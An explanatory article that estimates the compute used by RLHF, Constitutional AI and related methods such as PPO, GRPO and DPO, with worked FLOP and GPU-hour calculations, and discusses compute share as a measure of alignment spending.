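# The computing cost of RLHF and Constitutional AI, and its use as a measure of alignment spending

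## What are RLHF and Constitutional AI, and how is training compute counted?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Constitutional AI are methods of training a language model to answer as people would like it to. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model makes many of those comparisons using a short list of written principles. In systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, both methods come after the model has learned to predict text. They run on the same sort of chips as the rest of the training, so the computing they use can be measured in the same units.

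### Pretraining and post-training

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This objective stayed the same as models grew from the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 to the 175 billion of GPT-3 and the 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3 (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*).

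A language model trained only to predict text may well respond to a question with three more questions, because many web pages continue that way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making the model larger does not solve the problem. The OpenAI team trained GPT-3 further on human feedback, and its evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original model, which was more than a hundred times larger. Careful prompting closes only part of the gap. At equal size, evaluators preferred the further-trained model to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked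 examples in its prompt.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Some of it is fine-tuning on examples, in which the model still predicts tokens, but the tokens come from good answers. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the "policy".

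Where pretraining ends is partly a matter of convention. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes an intermediate phase called mid-training, which often keeps the pretraining objective but narrows the data towards the tasks that reinforcement learning will use later. Other researchers call this phase continued pretraining. Anyone comparing the compute used for pretraining and post-training has to decide which of the two includes mid-training.

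### RLHF and Constitutional AI

Reinforcement learning needs a score, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so RLHF learns the score from human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the approach on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the policy learned to earn a high predicted reward. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards that the network gives to two clips, its predicted probability that a person prefers A is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), so a wider gap in score means a more confident prediction. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ouyang and colleagues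 applied the method to general instructions with a team of about 40 contractors. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, trained a reward model on people's rankings of the model's answers, and then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model. They called the results InstructGPT and cautioned that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than to human values at large.

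Constitutional AI also uses a reward model and reinforcement learning, but a model makes some of the judgments that people make in RLHF. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant with no human labels for harm, using only about ten principles in plain English and a few worked examples. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles and learns from the rewrites. Then a model, again guided by the principles, picks the less harmful of two answers, and those picks train the reward model. Reinforcement learning with preference labels from a model is called RLAIF, for AI feedback. The researchers started with a model that RLHF had already made helpful, and they used human labels for helpfulness throughout. Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to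 earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. A developer can also change the objective by rewriting a principle, without commissioning a new set of labels. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of principles was "fairly ad hoc".

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In a report on a language model, "reinforcement learning" no longer reliably means RLHF or something close to it, as a reader could assume in 2022. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running the code against tests, and the result can serve as the reward. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), this removes the need to collect human comparisons and train a reward model. The rest of the process is much like RLHF. The policy generates answers, each answer is scored, and the parameters are updated. But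 RLHF, in Srivastava and Aggarwal's summary, remains the dominant method for alignment, whereas checkable rewards mainly improve step-by-step reasoning.

Such training can add ability. Zhang and colleagues tested this on small models whose training data they controlled completely, using arithmetic problems of graded length. Reinforcement learning let the models solve longer problems than any in their pretraining, provided that the practice problems were just beyond what the models could already do. On problems that pretraining had covered well, it only made the models more reliable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two predicted unseen text about equally well after pretraining, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't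 separate training on people's preferences from other reinforcement learning, but preference training seems unlikely to have produced most of the gain in a model built for reasoning.

Companies describe all this as a single stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls reinforcement learning the second stage of training and says it teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A figure for post-training, or even for reinforcement learning alone, does not measure the compute used for RLHF or Constitutional AI, because most of it may go to mathematics and code.

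### Counting operations

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.) *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for estimating a language model's compute from only the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens. The paper derives the rule from the structure of the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models share. Running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token, because the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition.

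Training costs more, because after each prediction the computer must work backwards through the network to find out how every parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, or 4N, and the total comes to about 6N FLOP per token. For a training run on D tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Pretraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The experimental models of Zhang and colleagues, with 100 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, each took about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth as much. Generating a single 1,000-token answer with the 70-billion-parameter model takes 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, not counting the compute used to read the prompt. Training on those 1,000 tokens takes three times as much.

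Reinforcement learning involves both generation and training, since the policy has to write its answers before it can learn from them. To compare it fairly with mid-training, Zhang and colleagues converted both into equivalent training tokens. In their setting, each token of a sampled answer counted as five-thirds of an ordinary training token. Five-thirds of 6N is 10N, which would equal the compute for one round of training (6N) and two forward passes (2N each).

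*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, still uses the same factors of 2 and 6. But the rule is an approximation, and two of its simplifications matter for current models. First, in a "mixture-of-experts" model such as DeepSeek-V3, each token passes through only part of the network, so N has to be the number of parameters that a token actually uses, not the model's total. Second, the 2N rule omits the work a transformer does to compare each token with the tokens before it. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, this work as a fraction of 2N is the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the width of the model (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network). For a width of 8,192 and a text of 1,024 tokens, the omission is about 1%. At roughly 98,000 tokens it is as large as 2N itself, so the true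 computation per token is double what the rule gives. Kaplan and colleagues could safely ignore it in 2020 because they mostly trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, but for models that reason at length before answering, leaving it out can cause a serious undercount.

### Chip time and money

Researchers often convert totals like 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP into petaflop/s-days, which are easier to handle. One petaflop/s-day is the amount of arithmetic a machine does in a day at a steady 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Ouyang and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing that FLOP figure by 6 × 175 billion parameters gives about 300 billion tokens of training text. The 70-billion-parameter example comes to about 73,000 petaflop/s-days. That is twenty times as much as GPT-3 for a model less than half the size, because the smaller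 model is trained on far more text.

A GPU-hour, by contrast, is a measure of time, equal to one AI chip in use for one hour. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common kind of AI chip.) Converting FLOP to GPU-hours requires knowing how fast the chips actually ran. If each chip in the example sustained 400 trillion operations per second, pretraining would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours. At half that speed, the same arithmetic would take 8.8 million. Researchers do not always measure chip time. For example, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports compute from the 6N formula rather than recorded chip time, which makes models of different sizes easy to compare but doesn't show how efficiently the hardware ran.

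This matters for RLHF because it uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. In pretraining, a chip can process thousands of tokens at once because the whole text is available from the start. In RLHF, the model also has to write answers, and it must finish each token before starting the next. The chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each token, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity unused, although generating many answers in parallel recovers some of it. The price of computing may also differ, because a company may run this work on older, cheaper chips.

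Reinforcement learning's share of training can vary widely with the measure used. Suppose it takes 10 units of arithmetic and pretraining takes 90. Each chip completes 4 units an hour in pretraining but only 1 in reinforcement learning, which runs on older chips rented at half the hourly price. Reinforcement learning then accounts for 10% of the arithmetic, about 31% of the chip-hours and about 18% of the rental cost.

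| Measure | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (units of FLOP) | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Chip time (hours) | 22.5 | 10 | 31% |
| Rent (price of one new-chip hour = 1) | 22.5 | 5 | 18% |

All three percentages are correct, and a company could publish whichever it preferred. Spending also includes costs that a FLOP count leaves out, such as paying the people who compare answers. Even chip-hours need adjusting before they can be added together, because a new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log all their computing in GPU-hours for public disclosure, along with the type of chip, so that the hours can be weighted.

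Such proposals have made a technical matter political. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered the public three measures of what happens inside an AI lab, including how the company divides its compute. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the company's warning that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not directly measure the overall effort. To interpret the 6% figure, readers need to know how much arithmetic, chip time and money RLHF and Constitutional AI require, and whether those amounts indicate how hard a company is working on alignment.

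## What does an RLHF run compute, step by step?

An RLHF run normally has three stages: fine-tuning on answers that people wrote, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's InstructGPT is a useful example because Ouyang and colleagues published their dataset sizes, model sizes, and most of their training settings. Nearly all the computing happens in the third stage.

### Fine-tuning and the reward model

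Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same computation as pretraining, 6N FLOP per token, but on far less text. InstructGPT's fine-tuning made 16 passes over about 13,000 prompts with written answers.

The reward model starts out as a language model too. The developer removes its final layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, and puts in a layer that outputs a single number, the score. To train it, Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Every pair of answers in a ranking is a preference comparison. If the person preferred answer A to answer B for the prompt x, the loss for that pair is

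loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The σ term is the predicted probability that a person prefers A, the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for their video clips. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when A scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 when A scores 2 points lower, so training pushes the two scores apart in the direction that the person chose.

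A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. The team put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step, so the reward model processed each answer once instead of eight times. This also stopped it from overfitting, which it had done when the team shuffled pairs from different prompts together.

Fine-tuning and reward-model training both take little compute. Suppose a developer repeated both stages with a 70-billion-parameter model, and every example filled InstructGPT's limit of about 2,000 tokens. Fine-tuning would then process about 0.4 billion tokens and reward-model training about 0.6 billion. Together they would take 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to pretrain such a model on 15 trillion tokens. This is an upper bound, because most real examples are shorter than the limit.

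### The reinforcement-learning loop

The third stage repeats a cycle of generating a batch of answers, called rollouts, scoring them with the reward model instead of human labelers, and updating the policy. The InstructGPT run used 512 rollouts per batch and 256,000 in all, which makes 500 cycles.

The policy does not simply maximise the score. For a prompt x and an answer y, it maximises

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

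on average over many prompts and answers. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point, and β sets its strength. For InstructGPT, β was 0.02. If the policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 10% more probable than the reference model does, the logarithm comes to 200 × ln 1.1, or about 19, and the penalty is about 0.38 points of reward.

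*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, so a policy that strays too far from those answers can earn high scores for bad ones (overoptimisation). Without the penalty, the policy may also settle on a few high-scoring answers.

The usual algorithm for this stage is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. The score arrives only when an answer is complete, but the algorithm has to decide which individual tokens to make more likely. So PPO trains a further model, the value model or "critic", which estimates at every token what the final reward will be. If the answer turns out better than the value model expected at some token, that token has a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely. For each token, PPO maximises

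min( q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is now the advantage and q is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clip function keeps q within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, as in InstructGPT, there is nothing more to gain from a good token once its probability has risen by 20%, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. Meanwhile the value model learns from its own errors, by minimising the squared difference between its estimates and the rewards that followed.

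The loop therefore involves four language models, and each of them processes every token of every rollout:

| Model | What it computes | Generating or scoring | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for every possible next token, from which the software draws one | 2N | 6N |
| Reference model | The probability it would have given to each token that the policy chose | 2N | none |
| Reward model | One score for the whole answer | 2N | none |
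| Value model | An estimate of the final reward at each token | 2N | 6N |

The reward model outputs only one number, but it uses about as much compute per token as the reference model because it has to read the entire answer first. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) calculates the compute per token in detail and finds it nearly identical for models of the same size, since all four models in the run are transformers with different final layers.

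### A worked example

Suppose that all four models have 70 billion parameters and that training uses each rollout once. The four forward passes cost 2N each and the two updates 6N each:

4 × 2N + 2 × 6N = 20N FLOP per generated token

Pretraining takes 6N FLOP per token and RLHF takes 20N, a little over three times as much. For a 70-billion-parameter model, 20N is 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP. A run with one billion rollout tokens therefore takes 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 0.02% of the compute for pretraining on 15 trillion tokens. A run with one trillion takes 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 22%. These percentages don't depend on model size, because the ratio of RLHF compute to pretraining compute is 20/6 times the ratio of rollout tokens to pretraining tokens. RLHF would need 4.5 trillion rollout tokens to match the pretraining compute.

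A billion tokens is a lot for a run like the one Ouyang and colleagues described. They capped answers at about 1,000 tokens, so their 256,000 rollouts contained at most about a quarter of a billion tokens.

The figure of 20N covers only the tokens that the policy generates. Every model also has to process the prompt, and in the formulas of Besta and colleagues the compute for scoring and training grows with the combined length of prompt and answer. When the prompt is as long as the answer, the compute per generated token doubles to about 40N. Training twice on each rollout adds another 12N, and some software adds 2N by recomputing the policy's probabilities for the finished answers before the update. For very long answers, comparing each token with all earlier ones also takes significant compute. A developer who wants stricter control over harmful answers may add a fifth model. Safe-RLHF,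 one of the variants that Besta and colleagues list, uses a separate model to score harm, which adds another 2N if it is the same size.

InstructGPT's training had another step that could have used more compute than all of these. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". A stronger drift penalty did not solve the problem, so the team mixed ordinary pretraining text into the updates, with eight passages for every rollout, and avoided most of the loss. If the passages were only as long as the rollouts, training on them took 8 × 6N = 48N of compute per rollout token, more than twice the 20N for everything else in the example.

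### Why generation takes most of the time

Generating the rollouts is only 2N of the 20N, a tenth of the arithmetic. Measured in time, it is usually the largest part of the loop. For the standard loop with four models, *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts generation at more than 68.4% of the running time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, measured 64% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter model on eight chips. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, timed each part of the cycle for another 8-billion-parameter model, which they trained on mathematics problems with 32 newer chips. Their loop had no separate stage for a reward or value model, so it is easy to set the measured times beside the arithmetic that the 2N and 6N rules predict:

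| Part of the cycle | FLOP per token | Share of arithmetic | Measured time | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 2N | 20% | 133.6 s | 72% |
| Recomputing probabilities | 2N | 20% | 17.9 s | 10% |
| Updating the policy | 6N | 60% | 31.4 s | 17% |

Loading data and copying the new parameters took the remaining 2.4 seconds of the 185.3-second cycle. By these figures, the chips did arithmetic about 13 times as fast during the update as during generation. The whole cycle would have taken about 52 seconds at the update's speed. If pretraining runs at roughly that speed, the share of GPU-hours used by a training run like this one is about 3.5 times its share of FLOP. In the example with four 70-billion-parameter models, the ratio would be only a little more than 2, because generation is a tenth of the arithmetic there, compared with a fifth here.

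Generation is slow because the chip must fetch the parameters from memory for every token, although a batch of answers can share each fetch. Zhao and colleagues found that one step of generation took 15.4 milliseconds with a single answer in progress and 24.4 milliseconds with 128. The larger batch therefore produced 128 times as many tokens in about 1.6 times the time.

A batch shrinks as its shorter answers finish, leaving fewer answers to share each reading of the parameters. In an ordinary synchronous system, the update cannot begin until the last answer is complete. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues with a batch of 128 and a limit of 16,000 tokens, throughput on each chip fell from 13.71 trillion operations per second to 0.11 trillion near the end. Depending on the length limit, only one answer was still running for between 46% and 82% of all generation time.

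Both experiments used mathematics problems, for which models write long answers of very uneven length. Zhao and colleagues also found that the share of time spent on generation rose with the maximum length. The gap between FLOP and GPU-hours may therefore be smaller for preference training on short chat answers than the figures above suggest.

One way engineers can shrink the gap is to overlap the stages, so that some chips generate new answers while others train on earlier ones. Besta and colleagues point out that generation then need not be the bottleneck, even though each answer still has to be written one token at a time. However, the policy learns from answers written by a slightly older version of itself, which can affect the result. Overlap also reduces waiting more than it reduces the work of generation. When Iso and colleagues tried it with 16 machines, the four assigned to training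 hardly had to wait any more, but generation still occupied the other 12.

Speculative decoding also shortens generation. A small "draft" model predicts the next few tokens, and the policy checks them all in one pass without changing the probabilities of the final answers. By drafting three tokens at a time, Iso and colleagues cut generation from 133.6 to 87.0 seconds per cycle. The policy processed four positions per pass and kept 2.77 tokens on average, so generation took about 44% more arithmetic, not counting the draft model, but 35% less time. A developer using this technique will report more FLOP and fewer GPU-hours for the same training.

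### Memory

The four models also have to fit in the chips' memory. A parameter stored at 16-bit precision takes two bytes, so a frozen 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes. A model in training needs much more, because the chips also hold a gradient for each parameter (the direction in which to adjust it), a more precise copy of the parameter, and two running averages used by Adam, the usual training algorithm. In a common arrangement, this adds up to 16 bytes per parameter, including the parameter itself, or 1.12 terabytes for each of the two models in training. All four models together need about 2.5 terabytes. The chips that Iso and colleagues used have 186 gigabytes each, so just storing the models would take at least 14 of them.

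That total excludes working memory. During training, the chips keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. During generation, they cache results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and the size of this cache limits how many answers they can generate in parallel. Besta and colleagues note that developers can compress the two frozen models or move them to separate machines, which is much harder to do with the policy and the value model.

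### Cheaper variants

The simplest way to reduce compute is to use smaller reward and value models. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter models for both with all their policies, including the 175-billion-parameter one. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, and using it would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. In early experiments, the 6-billion-parameter models led to equally strong policies. In the 70-billion-parameter example, this change cuts compute from 20N to about 10.9N per token, where N is still the size of the policy. The policy's generation and update and the reference model's pass account for almost all of the remaining compute.

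Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, removes the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, describes the value model as a substantial burden on memory and computation, and as hard to train for language models because the reward usually comes only at the last token. The policy instead writes several answers to the same question, and each answer is scored relative to the group. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, its advantage is about 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage.

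Without a value model, the loop takes 12N FLOPs per token instead of 20N, and the example needs 1.12 terabytes less memory. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek also used GRPO for its 671-billion-parameter model. A value model of the usual size would have required training a second network just as large. On checkable tasks, a program can replace the reward model too, which reduces the compute to 10N FLOPs per token.

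A GRPO run can still use more compute in total, despite the saving per token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt, because the method compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a set of about 144,000 questions. A single pass through them would produce 9.2 million rollouts, 36 times as many as in an InstructGPT run. At 12N against 20N per token, GRPO uses more compute once it generates more than about 1.7 times as many tokens. Some of those tokens may also do nothing to improve the policy, because all the advantages are zero when every answer in a group earns the same reward.

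Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, goes further and removes the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective with the drift penalty and used the fact that its best possible policy has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a factor that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). The reward is now written in terms of the policy itself, so it can go straight into the pairwise loss for training a reward model. Both answers in a pair share the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel:

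loss = −log σ( β log( π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β log( π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) )

where A is again the preferred answer and B the rejected one. The developer trains the policy directly on stored comparisons, with no reward model, no value model and no generation during training. Each token costs 6N for the update and 2N for the reference model, 8N in total. The number of tokens is also much smaller, because the comparisons are a fixed set. One pass through 100,000 pairs of 1,000-token answers takes 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP with a 70-billion-parameter model, less than a tenth of the cost of a billion rollout tokens with PPO. And since the chips process whole answers at once, as in pretraining, they are not held up by slow generation.

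| Method, with a 70-billion-parameter policy | FLOP per token | FLOP for one billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, all four models the same size | 20N | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| PPO, reward and value models of 6 billion parameters | 10.9N | 7.6 × 10²⁰ |
| GRPO with a reward model the size of the policy | 12N | 8.4 × 10²⁰ |
| GRPO with a program that checks answers | 10N | 7.0 × 10²⁰ |
| DPO (tokens of stored answers, not rollouts) | 8N | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

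Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO's weakness is that the policy learns only from answers already in the dataset. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simpler method, in which a model trains on its own correct answers. In one version the starting model generated all the answers, and in the other the current model kept generating new ones. The two performed similarly at first, but the version with new answers was clearly better later in training. The comparison didn't test DPO, but it suggests that generating answers during training has a benefit that a fixed dataset can't provide.

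A developer can also train only a few weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original parameters stay frozen and training adjusts a small set of added ones. This saves a great deal of memory, because only the added parameters need gradients and running averages. It saves less arithmetic, because the backward pass still has to go through the entire frozen network to reach the added parameters, and skips only the step that calculates how to change the frozen ones. By the usual count, this reduces an update from 6N to about 4N. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, are more cautious and count a LoRA update as at least 85% of a full one. Generation and scoring take as much compute as before.

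### Dividing a fixed budget

Wilhelm and Kao also asked how best to divide a fixed amount of compute among the parts of the loop. They split a run's FLOP into three terms, for generating rollouts, updating the policy and scoring answers, and tracked the update's share of the total. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO and LoRA. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they compared simple scoring rules with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning.

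The runs that earned the most reward spent about 72% of their compute on updates with rule-based rewards, and about 44% with the process reward model. Wilhelm and Kao warn against concluding that a better judge reduces the need for learning, and simple arithmetic supports them. For each token, the 3-billion-parameter policy needs 6 billion FLOP for generation and, at 85% of a full update, about 15.3 billion for training. If training uses each token once, updates take 72% of the total. A 7-billion-parameter reward model adds 14 billion FLOP per token, which lowers that share to 43%. The reported percentages are therefore close to what these FLOP counts alone would produce, whatever the best way to train may be.

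There is only weak evidence that the split affects the model's quality. When Wilhelm and Kao fitted curves to their first set of experiments, the left-out runs were best predicted by a flat line, on which the split makes no difference. The best accuracies with different reward systems ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 test problems, a difference that chance could produce. Which split looked best also depended on the test. The settings with the most updating often scored best on final-answer accuracy, while a middle setting often scored best when a model judged the quality of the reasoning.

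Their accounting is more useful than their search for the best split. They recommend that developers report the compute for rollouts, updates and scoring separately, because the same total can cover very different work. By the same arithmetic, scoring took about 40% of the FLOP in the runs with the process reward model and close to none in the runs with rule-based rewards.

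## What does Constitutional AI compute, and what does it replace?

Constitutional AI keeps the reinforcement-learning loop of RLHF but has a model do much of the work that comes before it. Bai and colleagues tried this in 2022 on models of up to 52 billion parameters and published enough numbers to estimate the computation it adds.

### Answer, criticise, revise

The starting model, which RLHF has trained only for helpfulness, often complies with harmful requests. The researchers gave it prompts written to provoke bad answers. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The software then adds an instruction to identify what is harmful in the answer, and the model writes a critique saying that getting into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The software next adds an instruction to rewrite the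 answer, and the model's new answer advises against getting into the wifi.

A principle is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. The team wrote 16, many of them similar. Some cover harm in general, while others cover one aspect, such as whether an answer suits young children. The software draws a principle at random, runs a critique and a revision, attaches the revised answer to the original prompt and begins again, for four rounds in all. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers began every call with a few worked examples.

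They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. They mixed in the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests, because a model trained only on responses to harmful prompts could become less useful. After this stage, the policy already writes roughly the right kind of answer, so reinforcement learning needs less trial and error to find one that scores well.

Some of this computation may be unnecessary. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions kept raising the score from a reward model, but Bai and colleagues caution that such scores become less reliable as they rise. Critiques clearly helped small models, but large models scored almost as well when they revised without one, and the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The team kept critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier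 to inspect. A developer who asked a large model for a single revision without a critique would need one call instead of eight. Using fewer principles would not reduce the computation, since each call includes only one.

### AI judgments in place of human labels

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, the feedback model, reads the conversation, both answers and a principle from a separate list of 16. One principle is to prefer the answer that a wise, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

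In the basic version, the feedback model does not write anything. The software looks at the probabilities that it gives to "A" and "B" as the next token and scales them to add up to one. If answer A gets probability p, the loss for training the reward model is

loss = −p log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

When p is 1, this is the same loss as in RLHF. When p is 0.8, the loss is lowest if A scores 1.39 points higher than B, so the reward model also learns how close the decision was. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

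The researchers also tried a version in which the feedback model writes out its reasoning before choosing. The reasoning normally ends in a firm verdict, which pushes p close to 0 or 1, and a policy trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting p to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped, and it keeps the target gap between the two responses' scores to at most 0.41 points.

The final reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF, with the fine-tuned model as the starting policy.

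### Counting the calls

The supervised stage used 182,831 harmful prompts. For each one, a model wrote a first answer, four critiques and four revisions, then two answers to compare, and the feedback model made one judgment. That is 12 model calls per prompt, or about 2.2 million calls. Two sampled answers to each of 135,296 helpfulness prompts bring the total to nearly 2.5 million.

Converting calls into FLOP requires assumptions about length. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) capped most answers at 128 tokens in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the constitutional runs kept the same settings. This estimate assumes 128 tokens for each answer, critique and revision, 300 for each preceding conversation, and 50 for each instruction. The worked examples for critiques and revisions take up roughly 2,000 tokens, and the estimate assumes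 that those for judgments are as long.

Most of the tokens processed are text that the model rereads. To write a critique, the model first reads the worked examples, the conversation, the current answer and an instruction. To write the revision, it reads all of that again, plus the critique and another instruction. Each call processes about 2,700 tokens on average, of which only 128 are newly generated. A judgment processes about 2,600 tokens.

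The estimate below also assumes that every model has 52 billion parameters and that reinforcement learning uses each of the 1.28 million available prompts once and takes 20N FLOP per token of prompt and answer.

| Step | Quantity | Tokens processed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers to harmful prompts | 182,831 answers | 0.08 billion | 0.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Critiques and revisions | 1,462,648 calls | 3.95 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ |
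| Answers to helpfulness prompts | 270,592 answers | 0.12 billion | 0.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Fine-tuning | 1,001,916 examples | 0.43 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Pairs of answers to compare | 365,662 answers | 0.16 billion | 0.2 × 10²⁰ |
| AI judgments | 182,831 calls | 0.48 billion | 0.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Reward-model training | 318,127 comparisons | 0.27 billion | 0.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Reinforcement-learning loop | 1,283,569 rollouts | 0.55 billion | 5.7 × 10²⁰ |

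The total is about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes an earlier 52-billion-parameter model from the same line of research, trained on 400 billion tokens. Pretraining that model took 6 × (52 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP, so the whole constitutional procedure took about 1% as much compute. Bai and colleagues had improved their pretrained models by the time they ran this procedure, and the share would be smaller if they did so by training on more text. Doubling every length in the estimate would raise the share to about 2%.

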